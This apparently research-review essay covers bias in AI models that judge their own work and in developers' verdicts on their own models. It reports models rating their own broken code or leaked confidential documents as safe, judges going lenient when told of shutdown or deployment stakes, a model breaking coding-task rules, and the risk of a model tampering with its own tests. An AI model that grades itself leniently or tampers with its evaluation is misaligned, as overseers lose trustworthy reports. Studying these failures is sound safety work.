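Some apparent self-preference could be random error, because a judge that can't solve a question often can't grade it either. Chen and colleagues measured bias as the gap between a judge's verdicts and those of outside models. By this measure, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a bias of 41.7 percentage points, and the much larger Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1. But a judge that chose at random would pick its own answer half the time. If its answers deserved to win 8% of the time, it would show a bias of 42 points without favouring itself. Random error could also explain part of the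 result in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, where Qwen ranked its medical answers higher than outside judges did. Ranking at random raises whichever answers belong at the bottom.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* deals with this problem by swapping one answer. The judge, the question and the rival's better answer stay the same, but another model's wrong answer takes the place of the judge's own. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

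(probability of voting for its own wrong answer) − (probability of voting for another model's wrong answer)

Researchers tested Qwen2.5-72B on 50 questions it had answered incorrectly from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. It voted for its own wrong answer with an average probability of 62.0%. When they swapped in other models' wrong answers, the figure was 42.7%, a difference of 19.3 points, or about ten votes in 50. Without the swap, a study would have reported the whole 62% as self-preference, although more than two-thirds of it did not depend on who wrote the answer.

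The researchers applied this control to four earlier experiments, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have measured. About half of the results remained statistically significant, and 44% showed either no self-preference or the reverse.

The 2024 result on news summaries was among those that reversed. On one set of articles, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 49% of the time but for other models' inferior summaries 67% of the time, so it was harder on its own work. (The sample contained only 59 of its inferior summaries, and another model, GPT-5, decided which ones were inferior.)

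Judges varied widely around the average reduction of 89.6%. On a set of maths problems, the average reduction was almost 99%, partly because seven of the eleven models ended up with a surplus below zero, which counted as a reduction of more than 100%. Qwen2.5-72B still had a surplus of 20 points, though on only 20 questions. Ranking judges by the raw figures can also single out the wrong one. On a set of coding problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own failed code only 25.8% of the time, one of the lowest rates, yet it had the largest surplus once the researchers applied the control.

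Within the Qwen family, larger models had more self-preference left after the control. On MMLU, the surplus rose steadily from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter one. On Chen and colleagues' data, it was about zero for the tiny Qwen and 9.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, though Chen and colleagues had ranked the two in the opposite order. People tend to choose strong models as judges, so the remaining bias matters more than its average size suggests.

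The substitute answers may have been wrong in more obvious ways than the judge's own. To check this, the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were less precise but in the same direction.

### Judges that mark themselves down

Another way to control for quality is to pair answers that are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two outside models score answers out of 10, then paired answers whose scores were within a quarter of a point. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted a choice only if the judge made it both times. They then took the rate at which a judge chose its own answer and subtracted the rate at which it chose a pre-selected answer in pairs that did not include its own.

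LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of these pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of about 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of about 23 percentage points against itself. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed no clear bias.

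Seven of the 20 judges failed to reach 80% accuracy when one answer was clearly better than the other. Of the other 13, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four marked themselves down by more than 8 points, and three fell in between.

The method depends on which answers the two outside models rate as equally good. LongCat may choose its own answers because they meet its criteria for quality in ways those models miss. On cases the researchers chose for their difficulty, human experts who grouped the answers by quality agreed with the models 79.8% of the time about whether a pair was equal. That is reasonable agreement, but individual scores could still be wrong. The gap of more than 50 points between LongCat and Claude is too large to dismiss this way, and it suggests that self-preference varies too much to correct with a standard discount. A judge that underrates its own answers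 also distorts a ranking, because it moves its rivals up.

### Criteria that a program can check

Precise criteria should leave a judge less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using 12 judges and criteria objective enough for a program to check. Some criteria were instructions from the IFEval benchmark, such as "no commas". Others were tests of whether code gives the right output, taken from 177 programming problems in the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The judges had to decide whether an output met each criterion by reading it.

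The researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed, and calculated a ratio:

(share of its own failures that the judge wrongly passes) ÷ (average share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most of these results could be due to chance. For example, GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 wrong passes among only 32 failures. The results were clearer on the code tests, where 8 of the 12 judges had ratios reliably above 1 and GPT-5's was 20.

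| Judge | Own failed code tests it wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failed tests it wrongly passed | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 20 |

GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it rarely passed other models' broken code. If it had wrongly passed 3.8% of those failures instead of 1.9%, its ratio would have been 10. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed more than half of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.7 even if it had passed all of its own. The ratio therefore makes accurate judges look more biased than careless ones. But GPT-5 also has the largest gap in percentage points of all 12 judges, so its low base rate does not explain away the bias.

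GPT-5's mistakes may also be harder to spot. It was the best of the 12 models at programming and failed only 337 tests, many of them probably for subtle reasons. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed. On these tests, GPT-5 was between 5 and 12 times as likely to pass its own failure as the other model's, depending on the model. Each figure comes from fewer than 250 tests and is very uncertain. A panel of five judges provides further evidence that the difficulty of spotting mistakes matters. It was about four times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models, even though only one judge was GPT-5 and the other four had no obvious reason to favour it.

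A judge may also repeat its own mistake. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes the code, it may misread it again when grading, and pass code that fits the misreading. Hiding the author's name would not prevent this, but a different judge might catch the error. However, the researchers also asked nine of the judges whether they recognised each output as their own. On the code tests, the combined ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judges recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. This suggests that recognition plays a part, although the outputs a model recognises may differ in other ways.

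HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. A program can't check most of its criteria, such as whether an answer communicates well or refers an emergency to a doctor. On this benchmark, Pombal and colleagues treated the majority verdict of five models as correct. After adjusting for how generous each judge was overall, they found that self-preference could shift a model's score by more than 10 points out of 100.

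That figure comes from Gemma 3 4B, the least accurate of the 12 judges, which gave itself almost 11 extra points. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points, enough to change the order of closely matched models. But the median judge gave itself only about half an extra point, and five of the 12 scored themselves lower than the panel did. Gemma 3 4B also gave 8.5 extra points to the larger Gemma 3 12B, so using a different judge from the same family may not avoid the bias.

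### Who appears to have done it

AI agents increasingly check their own work, as when a coding agent reviews a patch it has just written. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied how an action's place in the conversation affects the ratings ten models give it. In one version, the user presents the action in a fresh conversation and asks for a rating. In the other, the action appears as the model's own earlier turn, and the user asks for a rating afterwards. The action is identical in both versions, so its quality or style can't explain a difference in the scores.

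The models generally rated actions as safer and more correct when the actions appeared to be their own. In one test on software patches, a working patch outscored a broken one about 99% of the time when the model rated them in a fresh conversation. That figure fell to 92% when the patch appeared as the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Scores rose more for broken patches, which are the most important to catch, than for working ones.

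In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes forwarded confidential documents to outsiders. It rated the risk of such an action at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw it in a fresh conversation, but sometimes at 0 when the same action appeared as its own. Large shifts towards a higher risk rating were five to ten times less common. In another test, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve code with a security flaw.

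The bias was strongest when the judge had produced the action itself. When the researchers placed another model's code in the judge's earlier turn, the bias often shrank or disappeared. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed collection of other models' mistakes may therefore overestimate how well the monitor will catch its own mistakes.

Simply telling a model that it had written a piece of code made little difference to its ratings. When the code was presented in a fresh conversation, average ratings mostly stayed within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale, whether the instructions named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author.

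An August 2026 study of authorship labels seems to contradict this. Chae and colleagues had ten models each choose 20 story ideas from a list of 200, repeat this 30 times, and then score their own and one another's selections. All the ideas were ready-made, so no judge could recognise its own style. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But the self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, and dropped two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

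The researchers then added labels, some of them false. On a 7-point scale, the same selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own than when it was labelled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. This label also raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility, so the judges did not simply become more generous.

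The two studies' results are closer than they seem. Chae and colleagues' effect of 0.43 points is about 7% of their scale's range, and the 0.2 points in their second test is about 2% of that test's range. The half-point that Khullar and colleagues consider small is 5% of their scale's range. A half-point is small compared with a fall from 9 to 0, but it could still decide a close ranking. Judges may also be more easily influenced when rating story ideas, which have no right answer, than when rating flawed code.

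A model could also oversell its own work on a much longer task. For example, it might spend days on research experiments that achieve little, then write them up as a success. This alone wouldn't show self-preference, since the model might oversell anyone's results. To test for self-preference, researchers could have the same model write up another model's experiments with equally weak results, much as the swap control replaces one wrong answer with another.

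### Telling the judge what depends on the verdict

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge changes its verdicts when it is told what will happen to the model under test. Three judges each labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, giving 18,240 judgements in total. One set mentioned no consequences. The others said that models with low scores would be retrained, that they would be permanently shut down, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

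The biggest fall on the two safety benchmarks came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In one group of 150 subtly harmful responses, it labelled 33.1% as unsafe when the instructions didn't mention consequences and 23.3% when they promised deployment for high scores, a difference of about 15 responses.

The general pattern is weaker than this case. Gupta and colleagues counted 58 of their 72 safety comparisons as lenient, but that count includes some in which nothing changed. Their detailed tables show 46 shifts towards leniency, 16 shifts towards strictness and 10 comparisons with no change. The lenient shifts are still a clear majority, but the comparisons reuse the same responses and baselines, so they are not 72 independent pieces of evidence.

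Most of the leniency also comes from one benchmark. On HarmBench, judges were more lenient in 30 of 36 comparisons and stricter in three. On WildGuard, they were more lenient in 16 and stricter in 13. DeepSeek-R1, the judge with the biggest fall, became 2.4 points stricter on WildGuard's subtly harmful responses under the same promise of deployment. Across all 72 comparisons, the detailed results show an average fall of about 1.6 points in the share of unsafe verdicts. The paper's summary gives averages of 2.2 to 3.5 points, which its detailed tables don't reproduce.

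The researchers attribute the shifts to the stated consequences, but the design doesn't establish this. The neutral instructions were one short sentence, while the other versions added a passage headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", which also told the judge it was taking part in an evaluation. A harmless passage of similar length might have changed the verdicts too, but the experiment didn't include one.

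The deployment results are the most puzzling. Gupta and colleagues expected judges to be stricter when a wrong "safe" verdict could put a harmful model in front of millions of people, but all three judges were more lenient on average on HarmBench. The researchers suggest that training models to be agreeable may make them avoid harsh verdicts whenever the stakes seem high. A bias in favour of the model under test would produce the same pattern, because a "safe" verdict benefits that model in all three versions. A message in which a "safe" verdict harmed the model would help to separate the two explanations.

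DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers searched this reasoning in 4,560 judgements for signs that the consequences had influenced the model, and found none. If that is right, people who read a judge's reasoning may not notice that its verdict is biased. But the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should have appeared by chance somewhere in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so the search was quite likely faulty.

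### What reduced the bias

Researchers have tested several remedies, but with different judges and measures, so the effect sizes in the table are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without the remedy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation (Khullar and colleagues) | How often a broken patch outscored a working one | 11% in the same reply, 8% in the next turn | 1% |
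| Panel of five models (Pombal and colleagues) | Ratio for GPT-5's code | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Panel of five models (Pombal and colleagues) | Ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Rewriting all answers in one style (Chen and colleagues) | Excess wins that Llama-3.1-8B gave its own answers | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Rewriting all answers in one style (Chen and colleagues) | Excess wins that Llama-3.1-70B gave its own answers | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
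| Judging one quality at a time (Yang and colleagues) | Self-preference of four strongly biased judges | 15 to 31 points | 31.5% lower on average |

A fresh conversation is the most attractive of these, because it removed nearly all the error in the patch test and requires no second model. The judge was still rating its own patches in that test, so even if it recognised its own code, this did little harm. Developers may be tempted to ask for the rating in the same conversation, because this is simpler and saves money by reusing material the model has already processed. The main doubt is whether the result holds for agents that work for hours, since Khullar and colleagues tested only short exchanges.

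Evaluators can hide who wrote an answer by leaving out the label or disguising the style. In the story experiment, leaving out the label was enough, probably because the judges had no style to recognise. With ordinary text, Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, which removed roughly 60% of the measured bias. That measure also counts a weak judge's errors as bias, so part of the improvement may have come from the rewritten answers being easier to compare.

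Panels helped most on code, where the majority vote significantly reduced the ratio for four of the five members. On the simple instructions, Pombal and colleagues found no statistically significant reduction. One reason is that the judges tended to make the same errors. Even on criteria that every model's output had failed, they were wrong together more often than expected by chance, as the judges in Kota's panel on prediction markets were.

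Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chose the answer that won on most of these criteria. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% across the four judges. LongCat's fell by 70%, so the other three judges' fell by less than 20% on average.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce self-preference in any of the four studies that tested it. With the swap control in place, asking judges to reason step by step increased self-preference in the Qwen models. Yang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse, and Khullar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a larger reasoning budget. In Pombal and colleagues' test on simple instructions, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low reasoning effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, differences well within the margin of error.

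The remaining option is to measure a judge's bias and subtract it. This works best where a program can supply the right answers, but those tasks don't need a model judge. For subjective work, researchers usually have to use verdicts from a panel of models as ground truth, and that panel may include the judge. Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-oss-120B with a panel on which it had a vote, and it seemed neutral on HealthBench, with a ratio of 1.00. When they removed its vote, the ratio rose to 1.30.

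## Do AI developers rule in their own favour?

Unlike model judges, developers have a financial stake in the verdict. Outsiders have managed to check a handful of developers' verdicts and rarely found one that was plainly false. More often, they found that a company had chosen favourable test conditions or published a more confident conclusion than its evidence supported.

### Benchmark scores in 2024 and 2025

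In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had run the test itself, and the large jump made the launch more impressive.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch was still finalising those 50 when it published this account, so at the launch nobody could test o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never had. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before the launch. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that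 an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%, compared with 25% in OpenAI's own test the previous December. There are several innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI had tested a different model, had probably given it more computing time per problem, and had used 180 problems, while Epoch used a newer set of 290. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because 15 points is about four times the standard error for sets of that size. The gap also doesn't suggest that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers, since a model that had memorised them would probably have done well in Epoch's test too. The 25% was therefore probably real, but customers never got the combination of model and computing time that produced it. Epoch has since promised to disclose funding and data access from the outset.

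The second case is Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a small group of preferred companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they liked best. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, which on the Arena's scale turns an even match into one the higher-rated model wins 64% of the time.

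Luck accounts for only a small part of such a gain. If each variant receives 3,000 votes, the standard error of its score is about 6 points, and the luckiest of ten identical variants would score roughly 10 points too high. Most of the 100 points must come from real differences in how much voters like the variants. Choosing the best of ten models is ordinary product development, but it misleads the public if the company releases a different model from the one that earned the score, and it is unfair if competitors can't do the same.

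The Arena's operators replied that any company could test privately and that they published scores only for models that companies had released. Earlier that April, however, Meta had taken second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, that was not the version it released to the public. The operators then tightened their rules.

### A survey of sixteen colleagues

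By 2026, automated tests could no longer settle the most important verdicts, which concerned dangerous capabilities. In February, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had passed most of the tests meant to rule this out. In one, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, while Anthropic had estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of improvements to its tools.

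Their first answers were less reassuring. Eleven said that replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. Anthropic reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up only on the alarming answers, it would not have discovered whether any of the other eleven had misread the question and underrated the model.

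METR later read the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same unanimous result. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that their answers would help decide the model's safety level, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so METR considered it inaccurate to report that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

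METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It based this partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic seems to have reached the right conclusion from inadequate evidence.

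Anthropic also had little to gain from this verdict. A "yes" would have required a level of security that the company already had in place, plus a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic chose to write such a report anyway. The low stakes make deliberate slanting unlikely, but they also make the survey a poor guide to how the company would ask the question if a "yes" stopped a release.

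The choice of respondents may have mattered as much as the wording. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, while this one deliberately included ordinary researchers and maintenance staff. The new group reported smaller productivity gains, with a median of 100%. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. Both points are reasonable, so a company that chooses whom to survey can influence the result even if every respondent answers honestly.

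Anthropic had also lowered a warning threshold in a trial with biology experts. It had previously treated fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important warning sign, but changed this to 1.8 after consulting specialists. Experts working with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the change did not affect this verdict. But a later model that brought the average down to 3 would have triggered a warning under the old threshold and not under the new one.

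Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff also used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that ran the model's own tests and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a model with hidden goals could tamper with its assessment this way, but thought the risk small, partly because it had found no evidence of such goals. This reasoning is partly circular, because the model may have helped to repair some of the tests behind that finding. Using a model as a reviewer can also expose faults, as when a Claude-based check of the results flagged that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly broken the rules of a coding task.

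The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model but said its process was "breaking down" (Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*). He added that every other developer's system was worse.

### Just under a factor of two

By August 2026 Anthropic was using a different threshold for automated research, which a model can cross if AI progress doubles in speed. In its public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic expressed less certainty. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress had accelerated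 by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording was defensible because it matched the company's best estimate. But it left out how close the call was, which only someone with the private report could have known. Anthropic stood to gain from answering "not yet", because crossing the threshold can trigger a full outside review.

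METR then made its own estimate. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks without payment, conducted about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

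The interval is too wide to say with confidence whether the true figure is above or below two. METR said only that it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold. The dispute is therefore mainly about who should get the benefit of the doubt. Anthropic wrote the threshold as an early warning, which is most useful if the company acts on it while the evidence is still uncertain.

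Readers can check little of this for themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and state which of them depended on redacted material. This was an improvement on METR's review of the February report, when Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it didn't use that right and redacted nothing. But on many points the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

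Outside checks before a release have been much more limited. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it wrote that "external testing" by METR had produced findings consistent with Anthropic's own verdict on automated research. But METR (2026) explains that its assessment relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a small number of tests itself, during ten working days of access. Many readers of Anthropic's sentence would probably imagine more testing than that. Any bias in Anthropic's scores could also have biased METR's assessment.

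For the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again worked unpaid and let Anthropic review and edit the text before signing off on it. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. It had made these observations by 23 September, before it finished a longer assessment in which it had much greater access to internal information.

### Who defines the milestone

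A company can also benefit from how people define a milestone. Before October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. TechRadar describes the clause as vague and says OpenAI alone could trigger it. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI as soon as possible, to regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had a reason to delay the declaration.

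The contract gave OpenAI a reason to find its models more capable, whereas in safety testing a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to find it less capable. OpenAI could therefore have been tempted to understate a model's abilities to the public and overstate them to its partner.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on two remedies: an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and less would depend on that declaration. OpenAI announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run until 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. But Microsoft's exclusive rights would still last only until AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods would end early if the panel confirmed AGI before 2030. Willison records that in February 2026 the companies said the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had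 been reached were unchanged.

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the panel in April 2026. *Openai microsoft renegotiate contract* reports that under the new terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue and then end "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The panel never ruled on a declaration, so nobody knows whether it would have been impartial. The new terms made that question irrelevant, because the payments no longer depend on a verdict. This remedy suits a commercial contract, where the parties can pick a date instead. It is harder to apply to a safety threshold, because the threshold exists to make something depend on the verdict.

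The same issue arose in November 2026, when OpenAI proposed a yardstick for limiting AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before it receives further training on particular tasks (lower is better). He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made the broader case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

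A shared number would leave companies less room for interpretation than a staff survey does, but the choice of number can favour one of them. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and companies divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total error of 2. A model that treats the word as one token has an error per token of 2, while a model that splits it into two tokens has an error per token of 1. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A simple per-token limit would therefore make Anthropic look closer to the threshold than OpenAI. Measuring error per character would largely solve this problem, and OpenAI's proposal doesn't rule that out.

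The proposal would also constrain OpenAI. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for 13 models that OpenAI published with the proposal. The logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as this figure falls from 0.70 to 0.68. OpenAI would have taken eleven months to cross that range at the old pace, but would take about seven weeks at the new one. However, OpenAI measured perplexity on a sample of its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

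Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and welcomed shared measures, but identified three drawbacks of using perplexity as a limit. It misses what models learn from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the figure through their choice of training data and test format, and a limit might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used OpenAI's models as examples, with loss (the logarithm of perplexity) beside Anthropic's capability index:

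| Model | Loss before further training (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable by this index. The limit has the same weakness when applied to Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

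Anthropic has an interest here too, since it built the index and might be the first to reach a badly designed perplexity limit. But data on other companies' models give its first objection some support. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models anyone can download and estimated that those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast over time as the best models overall (52%, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If this also holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the result transfers so neatly, especially once a limit gives companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

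### Verdicts against the developer's interest

Developers have also published results that hurt them. OpenAI's perplexity figures, for example, gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for sharing them to its own disadvantage. In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic itself published the five alarming survey answers in its system card, where it also called its case against automated research "more tenuous than for any previous model."

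Less visible choices may be better evidence, because they bring a company little credit. The Opus 4.6 system card contains two. On MCP-Atlas, a test of how well models use software tools, Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at its maximum effort setting and 62.7% one setting lower. Anthropic put the lower score, which ranked third of five models, in its main table and mentioned the higher score, which would have ranked first, in a footnote. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% with the standard software that Anthropic used for its own model and 64.7% with OpenAI's software. Anthropic used the higher figure in its table, which reduced Opus 4.6's lead from about 8 points to less than 1.

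In its safety tests, Anthropic used the highest score from any version of Opus 4.6 that it had saved during training, including versions without safeguards. This makes a dangerous result more likely, and a company that only wanted to pass would do the opposite. The same document contains both a survey with leading questions and several choices that went against the company, so quoting it selectively could make Anthropic look either careless or scrupulous.

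Pausing costs a developer more than adding a footnote, because it delays products that earn money. OpenAI halted the training of its strongest models in September, and Anthropic paused new releases in November. But a pause can also serve a company that wants common rules for the whole industry, because a company that has already stopped can more persuasively ask others to do the same. Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for developers to slow down together.

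It isn't always clear which verdict a company would prefer. An estimate that research has become twice as fast is bad news for a safety team, but it may be good news for investors. If Anthropic had announced in August that it had crossed the threshold, critics could have accused it of advertising. A developer may therefore have opposing interests in the same estimate, and a verdict that goes against one may still serve the other.

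### What it would take to measure the bias

These cases can't show how often developers rule in their own favour, because outsiders tend to examine verdicts that already look suspicious. Suppose developers reach 200 verdicts in a year and ten of them, or 5%, are biased. If outsiders examine the eight most suspicious and find four biased, the rate among examined verdicts is 50%. Known cases can also understate the problem, because METR can study internal evidence only at companies that let it in, and a company with something to hide may not. Anthropic appears so often in this record partly because it publishes a lot and has given METR unusual access, so counting known faults would make a more secretive company look better.

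Comparing developers' benchmark scores with independent ones would measure the bias directly, but no one seems to have done this systematically. A fair comparison would be difficult because scores depend on more than the model. GPT-5.2-Codex's score moved by 7 points when only the software around it changed. Testers would need to use the same model version, software, computing time and problems as the developer. They would also need to choose scores at random from a complete list, including tests that companies ran but never published, or they would miss the selective reporting that *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes.

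Researchers should then compare the gap between a developer and an outsider with the gap between two outsiders. If two laboratories with no stake in the result often differ by 5 points, a developer's figure that is 5 points above an outsider's is weak evidence of bias. A consistent bias would show up in the average gap over many comparisons. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 6 points, researchers would need about 70 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of 2 points.

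Threshold verdicts are harder to study because nobody knows the right answers and there are few verdicts to examine. Anthropic publishes a risk report only two to four times a year. A panel could rule on the same unredacted evidence without knowing the company's verdict, and researchers could count how often the company was more lenient than the panel. The count would have to include verdicts the company considered easy, and a useful rate would probably require data from several companies over several years. The panel might also be wrong, so the result would show how much the two differ rather than how often the company is mistaken.

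The effect of a leading survey is much easier to test. A developer could give half of its staff a neutrally worded survey and the other half the wording Anthropic used, then follow up on a random sample of both the alarming and the reassuring answers. With 100 people in each group, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 10% of one group and 25% of the other gave alarming answers. Anthropic could run this experiment on its next model without showing an outsider any confidential evidence.

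## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Nobody has yet run an experiment on who should appoint the evaluators of AI systems, but economists have run one on the auditors of polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) changed the way about half of the factories in the study got their auditors. They then had other people remeasure the same pollution to see which auditors had told the truth.

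### How factories bought a pass

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the plant and the state regulator. Under the ordinary system, the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee.

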